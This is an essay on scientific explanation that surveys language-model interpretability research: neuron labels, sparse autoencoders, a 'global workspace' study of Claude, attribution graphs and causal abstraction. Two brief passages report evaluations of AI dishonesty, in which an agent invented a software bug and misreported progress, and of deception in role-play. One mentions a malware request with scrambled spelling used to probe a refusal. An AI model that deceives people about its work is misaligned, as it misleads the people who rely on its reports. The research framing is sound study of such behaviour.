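Some explanations do not seem to mention causes. The American philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and she would have failed whatever method she used. Lange calls such explanations distinctively mathematical, and thinks they work by showing that the outcome was more strongly necessary than any law of nature could make it.

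Carl Craver and Mark Povich objected that we can reverse the example. Suppose another mother does divide her strawberries evenly among three children. It follows that she did not have 23, but her dividing them evenly doesn't explain why. Both deductions use the same arithmetic, so something besides mathematical necessity must settle which of them explains. An interventionist can suggest that it is what would happen if we changed things. Giving the first mother one more strawberry would have let her succeed, whereas changing how a mother shares out her strawberries doesn't change how many she started with. If so, the example is less independent of causes than it looks.

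Kepler's second law lies somewhere in between. Newton proved that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times under any force that always points towards the Sun, however strong the force is and however it changes with distance. His proof is mostly geometry. It begins with a fact about a cause, the direction of the Sun's pull, but shows that almost everything else about that cause makes no difference. Someone who deduced equal areas from the full law of gravitation would get the right answer but might never notice that the inverse square was irrelevant.

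Lange's most ambitious examples are conservation laws. Gravity and electrical forces both conserve energy, and he thinks this may be no coincidence, because the conservation of energy may limit what forces there could have been. On this view, the law explains why every force conserves energy without causing any of them to do so. Philosophers still dispute whether conservation laws limit the possible forces in this way or only summarize what the actual forces have in common. If they only summarize, they are another long list, like the conjunction of Kepler's and Boyle's laws.

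### Laws that nobody has explained

Each of these explanations rests on some law that it does not explain. Mill called a law "ultimate" if it could not be deduced from anything more general. He was not sure anyone had yet found one, but he was certain that they existed and thought there must be at least one for every distinguishable sensation. Even if a physicist discovered which motion always precedes a sensation of red, Mill argued, the connection between that motion and the sensation would still be a separate law.

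Mill admitted that explaining one law by another is "but substituting one mystery for another". Critics of science have taken this to mean that science never really explains anything. The usual answer is that an unexplained law can still explain other things, just as a spark explains a fire even if nobody knows what caused the spark. Friedman thought this answer incomplete, because a critic can still ask what we gain by exchanging one puzzle for another. He replied that we exchange many puzzles for a few. On this view, the basic laws need not seem natural or self-evident.

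Friedman's reply is convincing for Newton's theory, even though nobody has found a satisfactory way to do the counting. Before Newton, the fall of stones, the orbit of the Moon and the periods of the planets were separate facts. Afterwards, anyone who accepted a few laws and some collocations could deduce them all. Newton could not explain the law of gravitation itself. Einstein's theory explained it in 1915 as an approximation for weak gravity and slow motion, and physicists did not have to change the deduction of Kepler's third law from Newton's law.

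## Labels for the parts of a language model

Newton could start from regularities that Kepler and Galileo had already found. People who study language models usually have no such regularities for the parts of a network, so many begin by working out what kind of text activates each part. They might label a neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers, "mentions of legal contracts". This is an explanation by class, because the label describes what the texts that activate the neuron have in common. But if the neuron has no effect on the model's output, the label can be accurate without explaining anything the model does.

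### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and picks out the passages where the activation is highest. If these passages are about leases and employment terms, "mentions of legal contracts" is a reasonable guess. To score the guess, someone who has only the label predicts the neuron's activations on new passages, and the researcher compares the predictions with the actual activations.

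Doing this by hand for a whole network is too slow. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, and to test the labels. GPT-4 first received passages with a neuron's activation beside each token and wrote a short description. In a separate step, it used only the description to estimate the activation at each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activations.

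Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons this way. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and GPT-4's labels were still worse than people's. OpenAI also acknowledged that the labels only describe a correlation between text and activation. For example, the label "full stops" fits a neuron that is active on full stops, whether the neuron makes the next word start with a capital letter or helps to keep count of the sentences.

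### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to label. One likely reason is that a layer can represent more properties than it has neurons if only a few of them are present at a time. Each property would then correspond to a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. It approximates the layer's list of activations, *x*, as a sum

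*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is the strength of one feature on the current token. There are many more features than neurons, but training forces nearly all the strengths to be zero on any one token. With typical settings, a layer with 512 activations would get 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply the method to language models.

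Labelling features has since become cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its software could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The group also found that the labels were similar to human-written ones.

Researchers disagree about which units to label. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a part of the network does to its input, over sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce the activations at one point. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the model's own components do almost as well as a sparse autoencoder, which is an extra network.

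### What a good score can hide

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens. Its label, "mentions of legal contracts", fits 800 of the million, and the feature is active on 600 of those.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label covers the token | 600 | 200 |
| Label does not cover the token | 400 | 998,800 |

Precision is the share of tokens the label covers that also activate the feature, 600/800 = 0.75. Recall is the share of tokens activating the feature that the label covers, 600/1,000 = 0.60. So the label covers 200 tokens on which the feature is inactive and misses 400 on which it is active.

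A researcher who checks only the 50 highest activations may see none of these errors. If all 50 tokens are about contracts, the label looks perfect, because the 400 misses have weaker activations and the feature is inactive on the false alarms. Adding five random passages of 60 tokens each would hardly help, because together they would contain, on average, 0.12 misses and 0.06 false alarms.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a weakness in the scores for GPT-2 XL, which were computed from five passages with top activations and five random ones. They imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random passages mentions it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label could therefore be wrong about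 one of its two years and still almost always get a perfect score.

To look for both kinds of error, they had another language model list words and phrases that each label covers and put these into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron was active and checked whether the label covered them. They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one of their sentences but not on "Thursday" in another.

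Among these 300 labels, those with higher original scores did no better on the new test. The original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which would make any relationship harder to detect. But the low precision and recall are a serious problem, because these were the best labels available.

The scope of a label is also often unclear. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The related items could be all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for labels than English.

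### Patterns that change with the text

A label can fit one collection of text well and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. When they ran it on questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meanings of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. On novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

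Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers picked 25 neurons at random and gave two annotators the top ten sentences for each. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons. They also both found one for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. So a clear pattern among the top sentences is not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

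The patterns arise partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to one another, and so to share a subject. Each collection also contains only some kinds of sentence, so the subject changes when the collection does. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, and one found 40 in 25 sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that kept their meaning across collections. In 1.9% of the word-neuron pairs they examined, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, in all four of their collections. By chance, this would happen in only 1.7% of pairs even in a single collection. They advised researchers to test labels on several collections, since a label that fits one may not fit another.

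### Changing the neuron

Even an accurate label might not describe how the model uses the neuron. To find out, Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons with a form of activation patching, which the next section describes. In their example, a researcher runs the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but gives a neuron labelled "years" the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron supplies the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

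They ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task they chose the neurons whose labels best matched the relevant concept, and changed them together. On most tasks this worked no better than changing the same number of random neurons, though labels about numbers did better than chance. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, rather than by their labels, worked much better on every task.

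Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself. This alone would not show that the neurons are irrelevant, since each of several might be enough to produce the answer, like the unwashed students in Vienna. But some large groups of neurons did control the answer, and the labels were mostly no use for finding them, which this redundancy does not explain. A researcher who wanted to know why the model answered 2024 would have learned little from reading the labels.

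### Labels on a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether autoencoder features get good labels only in networks that have learned something. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights. These copies cannot continue text sensibly. The researchers trained autoencoders on both the original models and the copies, picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and had a language model label them.

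The researchers scored most of the labels by "fuzzing". In this test, a second prompt gives a language model a label and some passages with certain tokens marked, and the model has to say whether the feature is active on those tokens. In the larger Pythia models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell close to guessing only in a control where they gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared.

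An autoencoder can find a direction for the word "contract" even in the control, a network with random weights, probably because the word enters as the same list of numbers each time and the fixed weights scramble that list in the same way. The label "the word 'contract'" may then describe the feature perfectly, but it cannot explain an ability to write good sentences, because the random network has no such ability.

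The evidence is mixed. Heap and colleagues report that the label scores for random networks were lower in the smaller Pythia models. They also report that earlier researchers found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer networks. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

The features also differed in a way that the label scores did not measure. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

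*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*, counted over its strongest examples. A feature active only on "contract" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find something real in trained models, but conclude that a high average label score does not show that they have.

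### Better labels

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Bills and colleagues raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, checking them, and revising the label. Testing against random networks is also becoming an expected control, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether autoencoders themselves do better than random baselines.

These remedies improve the description of when a unit is active. Another approach is to label a unit by its effects, for example by finding which words become more likely when its activation rises. This could separate the two possible roles of the neuron for full stops, because only one of them would make capitalised words more likely. Such a label already describes what the unit causes, though its average effect may differ from its effect in a particular sentence.

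### A "global workspace" in Claude

The largest recent classification of this kind starts from effects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) claims that certain representations inside Anthropic's Claude models form a "global workspace". The term comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously. In this theory, a person can report information and reason with it once it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all these processes.

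At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer adds to. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to this list in one layer, *h*ₗ, affect the final list, *h*, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

This average lets them find, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction in layer *l* that tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

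They then tested for five properties that the theory attributes to a workspace. Most of the tests swap one word's direction for another's and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. The results in the table are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can report the content | Ask the model to think of a sport, then exchange "soccer" for "rugby" | The answer became rugby; in similar tests the new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
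| Instructions can change the content | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" was the strongest word in several layers |
| Reasoning depends on the content | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then exchange "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed from 8 to 6; similar exchanges worked in 70% of trials |
| Many processes can use the same content | Exchange "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers changed; similar exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials |
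| Routine processing does not need the content | Exchange "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model named the language as French but still continued the passage in Spanish |

The first result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's output. The others are more informative. The last is particularly good evidence that the J-space has a limited role, because the model must have had information about Spanish elsewhere to continue the passage.

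Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-space had coherent content only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Its capacity was small, with about 25 directions active at a time, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. From one middle layer to the next, the model's weights amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

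### What the name predicts

Hempel held that putting a thing in a class explains it only if the class comes with general patterns. The label "global workspace" meets this condition better than most labels for neurons, because the brain theory it comes from implies things that Gurnee and colleagues could go on to test.

For example, according to the theory, when the evidence is ambiguous, one interpretation should win abruptly as it enters the workspace. The researchers put blends of two country names into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins to have coherent content, they settled close to one country or the other.

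Another prediction was that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection.

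Many theories would predict that training on text about honesty makes a model more honest. The effect of removing the directions is harder to explain without something like a workspace. But on a second test, of deception in role-play, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement. Training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it to 0.23.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to the brain is incomplete. They did not find clearly separate specialised processes competing for entry to the workspace. In the brain theory, signals travel back and forth between regions, whereas in a language model they pass through the layers in one direction. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and at some points the words it gives make no sense to the researchers. These limits may be why the early layers appear to lack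 a workspace.

The name also suggests consciousness, because neuroscientists use the theory to explain which information people are conscious of. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside assessment that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has them.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents invited responses from experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. Their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while Anthropic's paper was still changing, partly because of their questions. These discussions probably improved the experiments,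 but they are no substitute for other groups repeating the main tests on other models.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can yet predict which tasks need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions at every token and gave the model fourteen kinds of task. Multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of a text were almost unaffected, while translation and two-step factual questions got much worse. They describe the unaffected tasks as "automatic", but it is not obvious that answering multiple-choice questions is more automatic than translating. They also suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that does not need the J-space. Under that definition, saying that the workspace is unnecessary for automatic tasks would explain no more than saying that opium causes sleep because of its dormitive virtue.

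Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The "spider" direction therefore helps explain causally why the model answered 8, whether or not "global workspace" is the right name for the class it belongs to.

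## Tracing why a language model gave one answer

Replacing "spider" with "ant" tested one step in how Claude reached an answer. More than a year earlier, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had tried to trace the main steps behind particular answers from beginning to end. In their introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

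A person would probably reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. We can't tell which from this answer alone, because it would be "Austin" either way.

### How to build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used a diagram called an attribution graph. Its nodes are things active inside the model while it processes the prompt, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

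The first step is to replace the model's neurons with features that people can label. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process it at each token. A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer of neurons using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take the activations at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Their version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token.

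When the researchers replaced all the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases, though these excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. They also freeze the attention, so that each token takes information from the same earlier tokens as in the original run. With these two adjustments, the replacement gives exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt.

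Freezing the attention also makes the arrows easy to calculate. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this is above a threshold. To take invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature. If other nodes contribute 0.8 and −0.3, the total input is 2.

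Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, for instance putting several about Texas together.

In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

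### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital.

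For a more direct test, the researchers ran the model on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the features should have made no difference.

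Lipton's point about facts and foils applies here. The "Texas" features help explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", while the "say a capital" features help explain why it named a capital at all.

The experiment does not show how much each route contributed to the original answer. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, a bigger change than switching it off. They also had to activate the new features more strongly for some places that aren't US states. So a strong enough intervention on the two-step route can override the shortcut, but the shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin" on the unaltered prompt.

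The result is more credible because the researchers chose their labels and groups before they intervened, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit it. Some of the effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method guarantees them by holding part of the network fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answer.

### What the graph leaves out

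Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those examples, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The Dallas case is good evidence that a model can answer in two steps, but not that it usually does.

The error terms are one reason for the failures. An error term contributes to later features, but it has no label and no arrows leading into it, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out what had led to the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also warns that error terms often account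 for a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

Freezing the attention hides other steps. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that are active on option B, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right date. The model seems to do this by directing its attention to the correct option, and the graph does not explain why the attention goes there.

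The replacement can also go wrong after someone changes the activations, even though it matches the original exactly before then. How well the two match after a change matters more to an interventionist. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the real model and found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted the effect fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the replacement and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

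Researchers have partly explained how Claude adds 36 and 59. It seems to work out the last digit by one route and the approximate total by others. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

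### The Dallas case in other models

Other researchers have since repeated the Dallas case, so the two-step route is probably not peculiar to Claude. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe both the two-step route and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. It also automates the grouping and labelling of nodes, which is useful because a person who expects a "Texas" step may be too ready to see one.

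The shortcut is more doubtful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a toy model whose steps were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but did not show the model's actual steps. Common training methods encourage this by favoring transcoders that use few features. If the same thing happened in Claude, some of the direct link from Dallas to Austin may be two-step reasoning that the transcoder has flattened. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. The shortcut in Gemma-2-2B is weak evidence against flattening, because the public software for Gemma at first supported only transcoders that imitate one layer at a time.

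Philosophers have also begun to use the graphs as evidence. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude suggests what else to ask a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. The graph contains features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, although the prompt never names it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, Claude's first suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. The paper takes this as a sign that the model used something like understanding instead of a superficial association, but notes that the graph is only approximate.

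All these graphs explain particular facts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call them "execution traces" because each one follows a single prompt. The Dallas graph can explain why the model said "Austin" here, but not how it stores the capitals of states or why it usually gets them right. To explain those, researchers need to compare graphs for many prompts. *ADAG* begins to do so with a set of questions about capitals.

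### Activation patching

Exchanging Texas for California is related to a simpler method called activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those activations can affect it.

Researchers usually measure the change using logits, the scores a language model gives to every token before it turns them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits shows how much more probable the model makes one than the other. For example, a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable.

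Suppose that the original prompt mentions Dallas and the altered one mentions Oakland, and that a researcher measures the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The difference is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one. She runs the altered prompt again, but gives one group of activations the values they had on the original prompt, and the difference rises to 2.5. The score is

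(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

so the patch restores 75% of the effect. A score of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 that it restored the original preference completely.

Another group of activations might also restore 75%, so the score can't be read as these activations' share of the total effect. The score also depends on the scale. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Austin" would be 98.2% on the original prompt, 11.9% on the altered one and 92.4% after patching. The same patch would restore 93% of the difference in probability.

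The direction of the patch also matters. Copying original activations into the altered run tests whether they are enough to bring back "Austin", while copying altered activations into the original run tests whether "Austin" depends on them. If either of two groups is enough for the answer, each will restore it in the altered run, but changing only one in the original run will leave the answer unchanged. If the answer needs both groups, neither will restore it alone, and changing either will remove it. A researcher who tries only one direction can miss a group that matters.

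### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can show which activations matter, but "the model works out the state and then finds its capital" is a claim about an algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such claims are true. Roughly, an algorithm explains a network if its steps correspond to parts of the network and matching changes to both give matching results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definitions.

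Researchers make these matching changes with interchange interventions. The algorithm for the Dallas prompt has one intermediate variable, the state, which we can call *S*. If we run the algorithm on Oakland, *S* is California. If we then run it on Dallas but set *S* to California, it gives Sacramento. To make the matching change in the network, we copy the activations that are supposed to stand for *S* from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, and the network should also answer "Sacramento". For a perfect match, this has to work for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′:

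algorithm(*x*, with *S* from *x*′) = network(*x*, with the activations for *S* from *x*′)

Researchers usually report the share of pairs on which the two sides agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy. For example, ten cities in ten different states give 90 such pairs, so agreement on 81 of them is an accuracy of 90%. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test with Dallas and Oakland, though they tried only a few exchanges and adjusted the strength of each.

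Researchers have found ways for a true explanation to fail tests of this kind and for a false or empty explanation to pass them, although this test looks demanding. To pass, an algorithm must give correct answers to many what-if questions about the network's internal steps, including questions about combinations that never occur naturally, such as a prompt about Dallas with California as the state.

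### Backup components

Removing a component is the simplest way to test whether it matters to a model's answer, but the test can miss components that do matter, because others may take over their work. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found a few attention heads, which are units within the attention layers, that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over.

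Backup heads are like a hospital generator that starts when the mains supply fails, whereas somebody heated and stretched the copper rod at the same time. The mains supply keeps the lights on today, although they would stay on without it. An interventionist can show that the mains supply is powering the lights by cutting it while holding the generator off. Researchers can do the same in a network by freezing the backup heads at their values from the original run.

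To explain one answer, we need to know what a component did in that run, which we can find by freezing its backups when we remove it. An engineer who wants to stop a behaviour by deleting a component needs to know what would happen without it, so simple removal is the right test. The deletion may not stop the behaviour, because a backup can take over.

Ameisen and colleagues reply more generally that requiring every part of an explanation to be necessary is too strict, since several mechanisms often contribute in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues saw such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt. The reply is reasonable but easy to abuse, because when removing a component has no effect, a researcher who claims it matters can always blame an undiscovered backup. The researcher should have to find the backup and show that removing both it and the component changes the answer.

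### Too many circuits

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. The experiments use networks small enough for a computer to check an enormous number of candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

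Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when the rest is removed. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fit their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, from two algorithms to neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

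The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons available for each task, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. People who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Another reply is to choose the simplest circuit, but this did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems odd to reject a completely different account because it has one more node. Physicists also have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the same motions in different terms. Large language models may not have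 the problem, although someone would need to show why. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do.

The totals probably exaggerate the conflict. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. Some of the accounts may also be compatible, since a network can compute the same thing by two routes at once, as Claude seems to do with Austin. But the experiments show that a perfect score for one algorithm is not evidence against another. A researcher who claims that a network uses one algorithm rather than another has to test both. Lindsey and colleagues tested two-step reasoning against memorisation and found signs of each, though there may be other possibilities nobody has thought of.

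### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping that says which activations stand for which step. The simplest kind assigns each step its own neurons. Since networks often spread information over many neurons, researchers usually also allow linear mappings, in which a step corresponds to one or more directions. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without that restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

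The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. If so, the activations at any layer contain enough information to identify the whole input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then do all the reasoning that the researcher credits to the network. It can identify Dallas in the prompt from the activations, look up the state, replace it with California, and choose new activations that make the network output "Sacramento".

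Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They gave Pythia language models random weights and tested an algorithm for the task with Mary and John. With flexible mappings, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also found successful mappings for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. These matches satisfy a formal definition without explaining anything, as does the deduction of Kepler's laws from Kepler's and Boyle's laws together.

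Allowing only linear mappings prevents this but could hide real steps, since there is growing evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. One of their results, that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as training went on, suggests a partial answer. If an algorithm matches a trained network through a simple mapping, but matches random networks only through complicated ones, that is some evidence that the network learned the algorithm during training.

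The result for Texas and California is fairly safe from this objection. Each feature contributes to the activations along fixed directions, which the transcoder learned from general text. The researchers chose which features to swap and how strongly, but nobody trained a mapping to make the model say "Sacramento".

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, although they do not all mean the same thing by it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a definition under which an explanation has to be:

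- Model-level: it is about the network itself, and not a larger system that uses the network.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: tests could show that it is wrong.

This excludes explanations that cite only a correlation, a purpose or a general law. It also excludes many ordinary explanations of what a chatbot does, such as "it found the answer on the web", because these are about the whole system. A feature's label alone does not count either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude these explanations to separate one field from its neighbours, not because they think the explanations are useless.

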